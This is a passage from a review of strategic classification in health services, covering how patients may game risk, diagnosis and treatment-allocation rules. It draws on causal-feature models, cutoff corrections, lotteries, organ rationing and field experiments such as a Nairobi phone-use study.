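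The proof assumes that the graph has no loops, that the unmeasured factors are independent of each other, and that the direct links between variables are already known. It also assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average. This fails if, for example, changing the cause raises the effect in half the population and lowers it equally in the other half.

This rules out a general method for finding good incentives from records alone. It does not make the task impossible, and Miller and colleagues say their results "are not hardness results per se". Experiments can supply the missing knowledge, and medicine has more of them than most fields. For example, a service that wants to reward lower blood pressure can consult trials of blood pressure drugs. It also doesn't need the whole causal graph. The proof recovers every arrow by running the procedure many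 times with artificial costs, but a service has one set of patients and needs to know only whether the changes they are likely to make would help them. A service could also choose a good rule by luck, since the theorem is about procedures that always succeed.

In earlier work, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) studied how to design a rule that leads people to put chosen amounts of effort into chosen actions. They assumed that the designer knew which actions led to improvement, as Miller and colleagues point out. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) gave algorithms for learning to improve outcomes, estimate causal effects and, to some extent, predict accurately. According to Horowitz and Rosenfeld, these algorithms are for linear regression and need assumptions that make the causal structure discoverable.

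### When features and outcomes both change

Horowitz and Rosenfeld ask how accurate a rule can be when people's responses to it may change their outcomes, leaving aside whether it improves health. Changes in outcomes matter even to a designer who doesn't mind whether people get healthier, because a model can be wrong about someone who has recovered as well as someone who has lied.

Their model has three kinds of variable. Causal features, $x_c$, affect the outcome. Correlates, $x_r$, do not affect it but carry information about unmeasured causes, $u$, which do. In the stroke example, $x_c$ could be blood pressure, $u$ could be artery disease that nobody has diagnosed, and $x_r$ could be the patient's answer about leg pain when walking, which artery disease can cause. A patient who denies having leg pain changes $x_r$ but still has the artery disease. If $x'$ is what people present after responding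 to the rule, and $h^*$ is the true relationship between causes and outcome, the designer wants to minimise

$$\Pr[\,f(x') \neq h^*(x'_c, u)\,].$$

If the rule uses only correlates, nobody changes their outcome by satisfying it, and the problem reduces to ordinary strategic classification. But the same score now implies a different chance of illness. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 60 people truly scored 6, and 40 of them (67%) were ill. Once everybody in the manipulation band games a cutoff of 6, 240 people report that score and only 60 of them (25%) are ill. Collecting more of the new data cannot show which 60 are ill. But a designer who knows the original distribution and people's costs can calculate the 25% in advance, and Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that this is enough to find the best rule.

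If the rule uses only causes, a model fitted to the old records stays valid as long as those causes are independent of the unmeasured ones. That condition is easy to break in medicine. Suppose that, without artery disease, the risk of stroke is 8% for people with high blood pressure and 4% for people with normal blood pressure. Artery disease, which the model doesn't measure, adds 6 points, and it affects half of people with high blood pressure but only 10% of everyone else. The average risk is then 11% with high blood pressure and 4.6% with normal blood pressure. People who bring their blood pressure down to normal have an average risk of 7%, because half of them still have artery disease. A model fitted to the old records would predict 4.6%, underestimating their risk even though their health has really improved.

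A rule that uses both kinds of feature can face both problems at once. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method, CSERM, tries to predict the two changes separately:

1. It fits a model of the outcome to records from before anyone adapted, using the correlates as a substitute for the unmeasured causes.
2. For each candidate rule, it works out everyone's best response. It then predicts their new outcomes from their new causal features and their *old* correlates, because a false answer about leg pain says nothing new about the arteries.
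3. It chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on those predicted outcomes.
4. After the rule has been in use, it adds the new data and repeats the process. Since the new data contain altered correlates, it first estimates the original values.

An optional step favours rules that push people towards unusual combinations of features, so that the designer learns what happens in those cases. In a health service, this would amount to an experiment on patients.

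### What the simulations found

On synthetic data with one causal feature and one correlated feature, CSERM could improve its accuracy by changing people's outcomes. In one test it was 89% accurate, compared with 80% for a method that anticipated gaming but assumed fixed outcomes, and 54% for one that ignored adaptation. CSERM encouraged people to change the causal feature to values that made their outcomes good, so accepting them was correct. In another test, changing the causal feature turned good outcomes bad, and the best rule used only the correlated feature. In a third, no straight line could separate good outcomes from bad ones. The other two methods were right half the time, while CSERM with the exploratory step got everyone to change their features in a way that made 100% accuracy possible.

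Horowitz and Rosenfeld also used real data on card fraud and on spam. They took the features from the data, treated some as causes, hid others, and simulated the responses and the resulting outcomes. The table gives each method's accuracy among these simulated users.

| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores adaptation | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Retrains on all data so far, using all features | 71.6% | 78.7% |
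| Retrains on all data so far, using causes only | 63.6% | 79.1% |
| Anticipates gaming, assumes fixed outcomes | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| CSERM with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% |

Comparing the two retraining methods shows most clearly how much correlates contribute to accuracy. Dropping them lowered accuracy by 8 points on card fraud and made almost no difference on spam. Deliberately mislabelling some features, so that causes were confused with correlates, lowered CSERM's accuracy slowly, whereas discarding the same features lowered it sharply.

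In the experiment on spam data, one causal feature was designed to be beneficial up to a point and harmful beyond it, as weight loss can be. The method that assumed fixed outcomes moved 7.2% of users from a good outcome to a bad one. It calculated its own accuracy as 91% because it did not account for this harm.

High accuracy could also be expensive for the people being judged. On card fraud, CSERM with exploration raised the share of good outcomes by 12 percentage points, compared with less than one point for the other methods in the table. But users' average welfare, which counts the decision and the cost of adapting, was −0.65, compared with 0.25 under the rule that ignored adaptation. (This measure gives no credit for the better outcome itself, which would matter a great deal if the outcome were a patient's health.)

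### When a model should use only causes

A designer could avoid much of this machinery by dropping the correlates. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, work out when that is worthwhile. Let $g$ be the true probability of the outcome given all its causes, including the unmeasured ones. Let $\hat f$ be the probability from a model fitted before people adapt, and $f^*$ the best probability that the same kind of model could give afterwards. The model's average loss after people adapt is

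$$\underbrace{E[\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f^*)]}_{\text{incomplete information}} + \underbrace{E\!\left[g\log\frac{f^*}{\hat f} + (1-g)\log\frac{1-f^*}{1-\hat f}\right]}_{\text{transfer}} + \underbrace{E[H(g)]}_{\text{randomness}}.$$

KL measures how far one probability is from another, and $H$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is even to someone who knows every cause. Incomplete-information error comes from causes that the model's features don't reveal. Transfer error comes from using a model fitted to the old data after the meaning of the features has changed, as when the chance of illness at a score of 6 falls from 67% to 25%.

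A model that uses only causes has no transfer error, and its total loss has an upper bound. But it misses whatever the correlates would have revealed about unmeasured causes. This may be a lot, and the correlates can remain informative even after some people have gamed them. A model that uses all the features keeps that information, but its transfer error has no upper bound. The loss is largest when the model makes a nearly certain prediction from a set of answers that people with bad outcomes can learn to give.

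In simulations, the model with all the features did far worse than the one limited to causes when people could change the correlate much more easily than the cause. When the cause was easier to change, the model limited to causes did only slightly worse than the full model. For most patients, changing an answer on a form is easier than lowering their blood pressure, which seems to favour using only causes. But these guarantees assume that the causal features are unrelated to the unmeasured causes, so they would not cover the patients with both high blood pressure and artery disease.

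Under stronger assumptions, Góis and colleagues show that a rule based only on causes can avoid all mistakes. Suppose an operation is safe for most patients with a systolic blood pressure below 150, but only below 140 for those with an undetected condition. The service can require 140 from everyone. If all the patients between 140 and 150 can lower their blood pressure to 140, the operation becomes safe for them and the service is right to accept them. The only patients who still can't reach 140 are those who started above 150, and the service is right to refuse them. Some of the accepted patients will have lowered their blood pressure unnecessarily. If some patients between 140 and 150 can't reach 140, the service will refuse people who could safely have had the operation.

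In the paper's numerical example, the corresponding gap is 0.5. The rule limited to causes is the best linear rule when people are able to move at least a third of a unit. If they can only move less than that, the best linear rule uses the correlate.

In the same example, with acceptance worth 0.5, the stricter rule accepts 75% of people, all of them correctly. A rule that ignores adaptation accepts 87% but is wrong about 16% of the population. On average, people are better off with the stricter rule if being wrongly accepted harms them by more than about 0.43. The harm could easily be that large for an unsafe operation, though less often for an unnecessary appointment.

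### Diagnosis works backwards from effects

None of the features in Góis and colleagues' graph is an effect of the outcome, whereas most of the useful features in diagnosis are effects of the disease. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) calls diagnosis an anti-causal problem because the model has to infer a disease from its effects. One of the paper's examples is left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, which alters an electrocardiogram (ECG). A high body mass index can cause the thickening and also affects the ECG directly. A diagnostic model limited to causes of the disease could use body mass index but not the ECG.

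An invented example illustrates how much harm this could do. Suppose 1,000 people contact a service about a respiratory infection, and 100 have it: 60 of the 200 who live with an infected person, and 40 of the other 800. Nine in ten infected people have a fever, as do one in ten of the others. The service has 180 appointments. If it fills them at random from the 200 people exposed at home, it sees 54 infected people. If it instead sees everyone who reports a fever, regardless of exposure, it sees 90.

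Gaming reduces that advantage, but about 15% of the 810 healthy people without a fever would have to lie to remove it. If 120 of them falsely report a fever, 300 people qualify, and a random 180 of those will include 54 infected people, the same number as with exposure alone. Even then, the service could find about 70 by giving priority to exposed people with a fever and filling the remaining places from the others with a fever, provided the false reports come equally often from exposed and unexposed people. All of this assumes that patients are honest about exposure, which is a cause of infection but can also be misreported on a triage form.

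Blaas and colleagues recommend combining features too, though for a different kind of shift. They consider populations that differ in characteristics such as age or body mass index, not patients who adapt. Write $V$ for a cause of both the disease $Y$ and the measurement $X$. Then

$$P(Y \mid X, V) \propto P(X \mid Y, V)\,P(Y \mid V).$$

If only the distribution of $V$ changes, both factors on the right stay the same, so a model that uses both $X$ and $V$ remains valid, but a model that uses $X$ alone generally does not. In the infection example, 79% of exposed people with a fever are infected, compared with 32% of unexposed people with a fever. If an outbreak doubles the number of exposed people to 400, both percentages stay the same, but the share of all people with a fever who are infected rises from 50% to 61%. Gaming changes $P(X \mid Y, V)$, so the model that uses both variables is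 no longer guaranteed to remain valid. With the 120 false reports, the 79% falls to 62% and the 32% falls to 17%.

The benefit of adding $V$ varies. In one of Blaas and colleagues' simulations, a high measurement indicated disease in one group and its absence in the other. When the mix of groups changed enough, a model that ignored group membership did worse than chance, while one that included it performed as well as before. In another simulation, including it made hardly any difference. Blaas and colleagues also tested models on 21,837 public ECG recordings, raising the share from patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age to the model brought small and inconsistent gains but did no harm. When $V$ was only correlated with the disease and that correlation changed, neither kind of model was reliable, and including $V$ could make predictions worse.

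Blaas and colleagues did not test a model limited to causes, so the size of the loss in real diagnosis is unknown. There is some evidence that the problem is general. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites a finding by Hardt and Kim (2022) that using only causal variables reduces predictive accuracy. Asking how easily a patient without the disease could change a feature is probably more useful to a diagnostic service than asking whether the feature is a cause. Reported fever and an ECG are both effects of illness, but lying about a fever is much easier than faking a particular ECG.

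### Predicting a disease that has not happened yet

Risk prediction fits the causal models more closely than diagnosis does. A stroke ten years from now can't have caused anything in today's records, so any feature that predicts it must either cause it or share causes with it. A risk model limited to causes could still use blood pressure and smoking. It would probably keep more of its predictive power than a diagnostic model with the same limit, though none of these papers measures the difference.

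The same feature can be a cause of one outcome and a symptom of another condition. Some tumours of the adrenal gland, for example, raise blood pressure. If a patient with such a tumour takes tablets to lower their blood pressure, their risk of a stroke falls, and a model that predicts strokes should take account of the change. The tablets do nothing to the tumour, so a model that uses blood pressure to help diagnose it may now miss it. Taking the tablets is therefore an improvement for the stroke model but has the effect of gaming the diagnostic model, even though the patient does not intend to deceive anyone.

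Basing a model's predictions on the causes of disease encourages patients to improve their health only if the health service rewards low risk, for example by requiring patients to lower their blood pressure before an operation. If the service instead reserves a preventive drug for people at high risk, a patient who wants the drug has a reason to leave their blood pressure untreated until after the assessment, or to say that they still smoke when they have quit.

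## When the decision is a treatment: who gains and who is harmed by gaming

A rule that decides who gets treated should be judged by how much each treated person benefits, although counting mistakes is a reasonable way to judge a diagnosis. Suppose the treatment in the 1,000-applicant example improves an ill person's health by 10 units and reduces a healthy person's by 2 through side effects. If everyone answers honestly, a cutoff of 6 treats 180 ill people and 40 healthy ones, for a total benefit of 1,800 − 80 = 1,720 units.

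### Adding up the benefit

Bong works out what gaming does to this total when it changes who is treated but not how much the treatment helps them. Everyone outside the manipulation band gets the same decision as before. The change in total benefit is therefore the sum of the CATEs of the people in the band:

$$W_{\text{gaming}} - W_{\text{honest}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{band}} \tau(x_i).$$

The band in the example contains 20 ill people and 160 healthy ones. Gaming gives the ill people a total gain of 200 units and the healthy people a total loss of 320, so the overall total falls by 120, from 1,720 to 1,600. If treatment harmed each healthy person by only 1 unit, gaming would raise the total by 40, from 1,760 to 1,800. At a harm of 1.25 units per healthy person, gaming would leave the total unchanged.

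In this model, both the gains and the harm go to people who gamed. The rule had wrongly denied the 20 ill people the treatment they needed, so their exaggeration corrected its mistake. The 160 healthy people got a treatment that harmed them, presumably without knowing that it would.

Gaming can raise the total only if the original rule was too strict. If the rule already treats everyone with a CATE of zero or more, the band contains only people with negative CATEs, and gaming can only do harm. In the example, suppose that the 160 healthy people in the band split evenly between true scores of 4 and 5. Everyone with a score of 4 is healthy, so the CATE there is −2. The people with a score of 5 are 20 ill and 80 healthy, so the CATE is (200 − 160) / 100 = 0.4. An ideal rule would treat people with a true score of 5. A cutoff of 6 does not treat them if everyone is honest, so it is too strict.

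| Announced cutoff, if everyone who can benefit games | Ill people treated | Healthy people treated | Mistakes | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,600 |
| 7 | 200 | 120 | 120 | 1,760 |
| 8 | 180 | 40 | 60 | 1,720 |

A designer who minimises mistakes sets the cutoff at 8, while one who maximises total benefit sets it at 7. Bong splits the shortfall from the ideal into harmful treatment and missed benefit. At a cutoff of 6 the shortfall is 160, all of it from harmful treatment, and at 8 it is 40, all from missed benefit.

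Health services can make a similar error when they rank patients by risk instead of expected benefit. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026), Sheth, Anders and colleagues studied a Washington State programme that contacts people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, to help keep them out of hospital. Some clinics continued to rank their high-risk patients by predicted risk, while others switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce their hospital and emergency visits. Across 9,266 patients, the switch was associated with 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months. The callers did not know which ranking they had, but the study did not randomise the clinics, and several of the researchers work for the company that runs the programme.

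### Correcting the cutoff

Bong derives a general correction when the CATE is a linear function of the features, $\tau(x) = \beta^\top x + \delta$. The service publishes this function as its score and treats anyone whose reported score is at least $k$. If nobody gamed the score, the best cutoff would be $k = 0$.

Suppose that treatment is worth 1 to each person, and that changing the features by a distance $d$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d^2$. Small exaggerations are then cheap and large ones expensive. The cheapest way to raise the score is to change each feature in proportion to its weight in $\beta$, which raises the score by $\|\beta\|$ for each unit of distance. Raising it by $g$ therefore costs $\lambda g^2 / (2\|\beta\|^2)$, and a person will pay this as long as it comes to no more than 1. The largest increase worth making is

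$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\;\|\beta\|.$$

Bong calls $\rho$ the buffer. If the service announces a cutoff of $k$, it ends up treating everybody with a true CATE of at least $k - \rho$, so it should announce $k = \rho$. This is the same fix as adding two points to the symptom cutoff, and it also works only if everyone who can benefit from gaming does so.

When groups have different costs, a single cutoff can't restore the ideal allocation. In Bong's numerical example, the buffer is 0.90 for the group with the lowest costs and 0.35 for the group with the highest, which means the same change costs the second group about 6.6 times as much. If the announced cutoff is 0.90, nobody in either group gets a treatment expected to harm them. But people in the high-cost group can add only 0.35, so their effective cutoff is 0.55, and those with a CATE between 0 and 0.55 miss a treatment that would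 help. Announcing 0.35 would treat the high-cost group correctly, but it would also treat members of the low-cost group with CATEs as low as −0.55.

### Welfare, safety and fairness

A service that must use one cutoff has to decide which errors to accept. Bong compares three goals: the highest total benefit, the lowest cutoff that treats nobody with a negative CATE, and the smallest loss for whichever group loses most relative to its own ideal. The simulations use three groups, and the middle group's buffer is 0.70. The service knows the costs but has to estimate the CATEs from 6,000 past cases. The table shows average losses per person, measured against an ideal total of about 0.30.

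| Rule | Cutoff | Loss from harmful treatment | Loss from missed benefit | Loss in the worst-off group | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 0 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 | 87% |
| Highest total benefit | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 52% |
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 | 45% |
| Fairest to groups | 0.63 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 60% |
| Separate cutoff for each group | – | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 53% |

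Ignoring gaming loses about 45% of the achievable benefit. The three corrected common cutoffs lose between 4% and 7%, so total benefit gives little reason to prefer one over another. They differ much more in who bears the loss. The worst-off group loses nearly three times as much under the safe cutoff as under the fairest one. Separate cutoffs avoid almost all of the loss, but Bong notes that law or institutional rules may forbid them. A clinic would also have to explain why two patients with the same answers got different decisions.

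A service seldom knows how hard it is for people to game a rule, but it can learn something about the buffer from who manages to satisfy an existing one. If somebody who was 0.5 short of the cutoff got in, the buffer is at least 0.5, and if somebody who was 0.6 short tried and failed, it is less than 0.6. In further simulations with 1,200 such observations and estimated CATEs, Bong found that the welfare rule lost 0.012 per person, compared with 0.128 for a rule that ignored gaming. Using the top of the estimated range for each buffer cut the harm from treatment to a tenth of the welfare rule's. Some harm remained because the service sometimes got the sign of a CATE wrong.

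These results depend on favourable conditions in the simulation, where the CATEs are linear and everyone in a group has the same buffer. When Bong let people value the treatment differently or respond with some randomness, successes and failures overlapped, and no single buffer fitted the data. A buffer measured under one score also can't be assumed to hold under another, because it depends on $\beta$, so a clinic that changes the weights on its questions has to measure people's responses again.

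### When a lottery beats a cutoff

Bong looks for the best cutoff, but a rule could also treat a random subset of the people who qualify. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (Munro, 2020) shows that this is sometimes better than any cutoff. The main example is an online shop that makes $10 on a sale, or $5 if the customer has a coupon. Half the customers buy with or without a coupon. The other half buy only with a coupon, and then only three times in four, so giving one of them a coupon is worth $3.75 on average. The shop can't directly tell which group a customer is in, but the reluctant customers leave the product in their online cart for a while, so it gives coupons to people who do that.

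The customers who would have bought anyway learn to wait too. Munro assumes that waiting costs each of them between $0 and $10, spread evenly, and that a coupon saves them $5. If the shop gives a coupon to a share $p$ of the people who wait, a share $p/2$ of these customers will find waiting worthwhile. Average profit per customer is then

$$V(p) = 5 + 1.875\,p - 1.25\,p^2.$$

The gain from reluctant customers rises in proportion to $p$, the chance that a customer who waits gets a coupon. The loss to gaming rises with the square of $p$, because a higher $p$ attracts more gamers and gives each a better chance of a coupon. Profit peaks at $5.70 when 75% of those who wait get a coupon, compared with $5.63 when all of them do, though customers do worse under the lottery. The usual policy of treating every group with a positive average effect would give a coupon to everyone who waits, because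 coupons still add an average of $0.83 each despite the gaming.

Munro's general condition shows when to expect this. Let $\pi(x)$ be the chance of treatment for people who report $x$. Raising it slightly changes the total benefit at the rate

$$f(x)\,\tau(x) + s(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the share of people who report $x$, $\tau(x)$ is their average benefit, and $s(x)$ is the effect of other people switching their reports. With no gaming, $s(x)$ is zero and the sign of the CATE settles the matter. If the people who switch would be harmed by treatment, $s(x)$ is negative and can outweigh a positive CATE. If they would benefit, a cutoff can remain the best rule. In another of Munro's examples, a firm offers an upgrade to customers who complete a course, and only customers who would benefit from the upgrade find the course worth taking for it.

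A medical counterpart of the coupon would be a drug that a service offers to anyone who reports a particular symptom. Patients can only answer yes or no, so the service has no cutoff to raise. When they report a graded score, raising the cutoff may work better than a lottery. In the 1,000-applicant example, treating a random sample of just under 80% of the people who report at least 6 would stop those with a true score of 4 from exaggerating, since adding two points costs 0.8. But it would turn away a fifth of the ill people, and the total benefit would fall from 1,600 to about 1,410. Raising the cutoff to 7 and treating everyone who reaches it would give 1,760. Lotteries may still be useful for some graded scores. In Munro's version of the coupon example with a continuous signal, the best of the smooth rules considered still randomised, and earned $5.55 per customer, compared with $5.49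 for a rule that ignored gaming.

An ordinary randomised trial can't find the right probability, because it estimates the benefit of treatment without showing how people would respond to a different rule. Munro proposes varying the rule over time. The service announces a set of probabilities, gives people time to adapt, records the average outcome, and then tries another set. It chooses each new set using a statistical model of the results so far, favouring rules that look promising or whose effects are still uncertain. This method searches for the best rule directly, without estimating anybody's costs, and assumes only that outcomes change smoothly with the probabilities.

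To test it, Munro paid online workers to answer a short survey, 316 in each of two waves. Adding a $1 bonus for solving an optional algebra problem raised the share who solved it from 41% to 60%. The increase was 16 percentage points among people who said they liked maths and 19 among those who did not, a difference well within the margin of error. Munro then used these responses to simulate a planner, with an invented gain from treating people who like maths and an invented loss from treating people who don't. The best rule gave the treatment to 66% of those who solved the problem, and the search quickly got close to it.

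This kind of search would be harder for a health service to run than for a shop. Each round must last long enough for patients to learn the new rule and for their outcomes to appear, which could take months. Results would also differ between winter and summer, whatever the rule. Munro suggests testing several rules at once in separate groups whose members learn only from each other, but neighbouring clinics that share patients would not meet that condition.

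### From credit to medicine

Bong developed the model with credit in mind, and some of its assumptions fit medicine poorly. For example, it leaves the effort and discomfort of gaming out of total welfare, even though they determine who games. At a cutoff of 6, exaggerating takes the people in the band 104 units of effort or discomfort in total. When treatment does only 1 unit of harm to a healthy person, gaming raises welfare by 40 if those units are ignored, but lowers it by 64 if each matters as much as a unit of health. How much weight to give them is a matter of judgement, but it is unlikely to be zero for patients who are already unwell.

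Bong also assumes that the service can treat everybody who qualifies. Suppose instead that it sets a cutoff of 6 and has only 220 places, which it fills by lottery. People with a true score of 5 will exaggerate, which brings the number who qualify to 320 and gives each a 69% chance of treatment. That chance is too low for people with a true score of 4 to exaggerate. The service now treats about 138 ill people instead of 180. Even if treatment harms a healthy person by only 1 unit, the total falls from 1,760 to about 1,290, and ill people who told the truth bear much of the loss.

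The service could instead fill the 220 places from the highest reported score down. Competition, rather than the designer, would then set the cutoff, pushing it up to 8, the level that exactly 220 people can reach. The service would treat the same people it would have treated if everyone had been honest. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) studies the general case, in which people respond to the rule they saw last time. It shows that when many people compete, the cutoff settles at a predictable level, and uses this result to estimate how changing the scoring rule would affect outcomes.

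Donor organs are an extreme example of a scarce treatment. *Rationing through Classification* (Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer, 2025) considers a planner who can see which patients are having intensive treatment, but not which are severely ill. Intensive treatment helps severely ill patients while they wait and harms the others. Giving priority to patients who have it directs organs to those who need them most, until the other patients start to seek the treatment to gain priority.

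Suppose 50 severely ill patients and 50 milder ones are waiting for 20 organs. Any patient who gets a transplant lives 10 years. Without a transplant, a severely ill patient lives 3 years with intensive treatment and 1 year without it, while a milder patient lives 5.5 years with intensive treatment and 6.5 years without it.

| Organs reserved for patients having intensive treatment | Milder patients who seek it | Organs that go to severely ill patients | Total years of life |
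|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 580 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 597.5 |
| 20 | 40 | About 11 | About 553 |

With 15 organs reserved, a milder patient expects 6.85 years with or without the harmful treatment, and so has no reason to seek it. Full priority is worse than no priority. Under full priority, 40 of the 50 milder patients undergo the treatment, and the severely ill get four fewer organs than under partial priority. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer prove that when patients act individually, welfare is highest when the severely ill get as much priority as possible without milder patients seeking the treatment, and any further priority lowers welfare. This differs from Bong's result, in which gaming can correct a rule that is too strict, because here an organ given to one patient is lost to another.

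Transplant centres, however, usually choose the treatment for many patients at once. A centre that overtreats a milder patient takes organs partly from its own severely ill patients, so it has some reason to hold back. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer cite evidence that overtreatment of heart patients is more common in regions with more competing centres. But in their model, having fewer centres isn't always better. When there are very few centres and plentiful organs, centres can give intensive treatment to milder patients and withhold it from severely ill ones.

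### When nobody knows who benefits

Working out who gains and who is harmed requires an estimate of how much treatment helps people with given features. Such estimates exist for some treatments. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in outpatients with cancer. The drug worked well on average, but the two-thirds of patients with a baseline clot risk below 8% got no benefit and had more bleeding. A patient in this group who exaggerated their risk to get the drug would probably be worse off.

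More detailed estimates have a poor record. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, applied 17 methods to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients in total. One measure was the chance that a method correctly identifies which of two matched pairs of patients showed the greater benefit, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One method scored 0.97 on the patients it was fitted to but 0.49 on new patients from the same trial, where all 17 methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Simple models nevertheless predicted the patients' outcomes well. Aspirin may just help most stroke patients by a similar small amount, leaving little variation to find. Even then, a service that relied on the estimates would withhold a useful drug from people the model wrongly predicted it would harm.

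Analyses of blood pressure trials disagree about whether some patients benefit more from intensive treatment than others. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports that intensive treatment lowered cardiovascular risk by 9.4 percentage points among people whom a machine-learning model expected to benefit, compared with 1.7 points among people selected for high blood pressure. This would be a strong case for allocating treatment by benefit instead of risk, but Selby and colleagues report that two other teams used the same type of model on data from that trial and a similar one, and only one team found that the effect varied between patients.

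Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that used trial data to predict who benefits. They judged that 32% of the claims from models that estimate benefit directly were credible, compared with 87% of those from models that group patients by risk. Their criteria are easier for risk models to meet, because these models test one well-established pattern instead of searching through many. Nine of the ten credible benefit models had passed a test on patients from outside the original data.

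*Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) finds that extremely coarse estimates of treatment effects can still produce nearly the best allocation, because a service only has to put people on the right side of the cutoff. But the estimates must still correctly identify who benefits more, and in the stroke trials the methods could not do this reliably. Bong's formula would still produce a corrected cutoff from such unreliable estimates, but that cutoff would keep gamers out of a group the service had chosen almost at random.

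## Experiments with people who face a known algorithm

Most of the calculations so far assume that people find the change that benefits them and make it. Few researchers have tested this on real people, and the main tests used phone owners in Nairobi, American survey-takers and volunteers who pretended to be ill, rather than patients.

### Paying phone users to change their behaviour

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe a field experiment run in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app that recorded their phone use, including calls, texts, apps and battery level. Digital lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a loan.

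Each week the app offered every participant a "challenge". In control weeks it paid a flat amount, so people had no reason to change their behaviour and the researchers could record what they normally did. In other weeks it paid a randomly chosen amount for a particular action, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers estimated manipulation costs from how much people changed their normal behaviour. They assumed that changing a behaviour by $d$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, so somebody who earns $b$ for each action will add $b/c$ of them.

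The estimated $c$, with money in US cents, was 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A payment of one cent per action should therefore produce about 29 extra texts sent, two extra calls made or one extra call received in a week. Many of the underlying effects were estimated imprecisely, but together they were too large to be due to chance. Somebody at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found any change about twice as easy as somebody at the 10th.

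### A rule that allows for gaming

Björkegren and colleagues then built rules that predicted a personal trait from at most three phone behaviours. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, for using their phones like a person with a high income, for example. For each trait there was an ordinary rule, fitted to normal behaviour, and a "strategy-robust" rule, fitted to the behaviour the researchers expected once people were paid. The robust rule chooses a constant $\alpha$ and weights $\beta$ to minimise

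$$E\!\left[\left(y_i - \alpha - \beta^\top\!\left(x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta\right)\right)^2\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$'s true trait deserves, $x_i$ is their normal behaviour and $C_i$ holds their costs. The term $C_i^{-1}\beta$ is how much they will change their behaviour in response to the weights.

Scores are harder to correct when people respond differently, because an extra call could then mean either a higher income or a greater readiness to make calls for money. If everybody responded by the same amount, the designer could subtract a constant from every score, much as the service in the 1,000-applicant example added two points to its cutoff. The robust rule usually deals with these differences by putting less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent.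 The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, with a further 0.121 cents deducted for texts in the evening.

### Hidden and disclosed rules

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a hidden or a disclosed rule. Participants with a hidden rule knew only the trait and the maximum payment. Those with a disclosed rule also saw what each behaviour would earn and had a calculator to try out different amounts.

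People who had to guess the rule usually guessed wrong. Across all the hidden rules, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that lowered people's payments. When the rules were disclosed, 75% were in the direction that raised them, although most of these changes were not statistically significant.

The next table shows the typical error across eight traits, where error is the gap between what people were paid and what they should have been paid based on their true trait. The last column shows the model's prediction for a disclosed rule if people responded according to their estimated costs.

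| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Predicted error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 | $7.78 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | $4.02 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the hidden ordinary rule's. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower (p = 0.021). For income alone it was 5% lower, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

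Disclosure also raised the ordinary rule's error much less than the model predicted, by $0.86 rather than about $4.12 from its level in the control weeks. The model ranked disclosed rules well but overestimated how much gaming would harm the rules most vulnerable to it. A health service that made the same mistake might raise its cutoff too far.

The 23% figure is uncertain. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in their online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, repeat the comparison using only people they had never paid for any of the behaviours in the rule. When both rules were disclosed, the robust one still had the lower error, $4.11 against $4.68. But the ordinary rule's error was higher when hidden, at $5.12, so disclosure did not seem to hurt it. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of $0.45, and the difference may be noise. It could also mean that disclosure does the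 most damage when people have already practised.

The rules were poor predictors even before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. The researchers favoured traits for which the two versions differed, so the robust version's advantage may be larger than usual. They considered predicting categories of depression from the PHQ-9, a nine-question screening questionnaire, but none of the eight traits they used was medical.

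### Effort in the wrong place

The Kenyan participants could use a calculator to see which behaviours paid best. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested whether people can work this out from a chart. They asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on a college application that an AI system would assess. Each participant saw a bar chart showing the true weight of every feature, such as the résumé and the cover letter, and divided ten hours of preparation between them. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points, each of the next four added 2.5 and each further hour added 1.

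| Features | Weights | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 27 | 21 |
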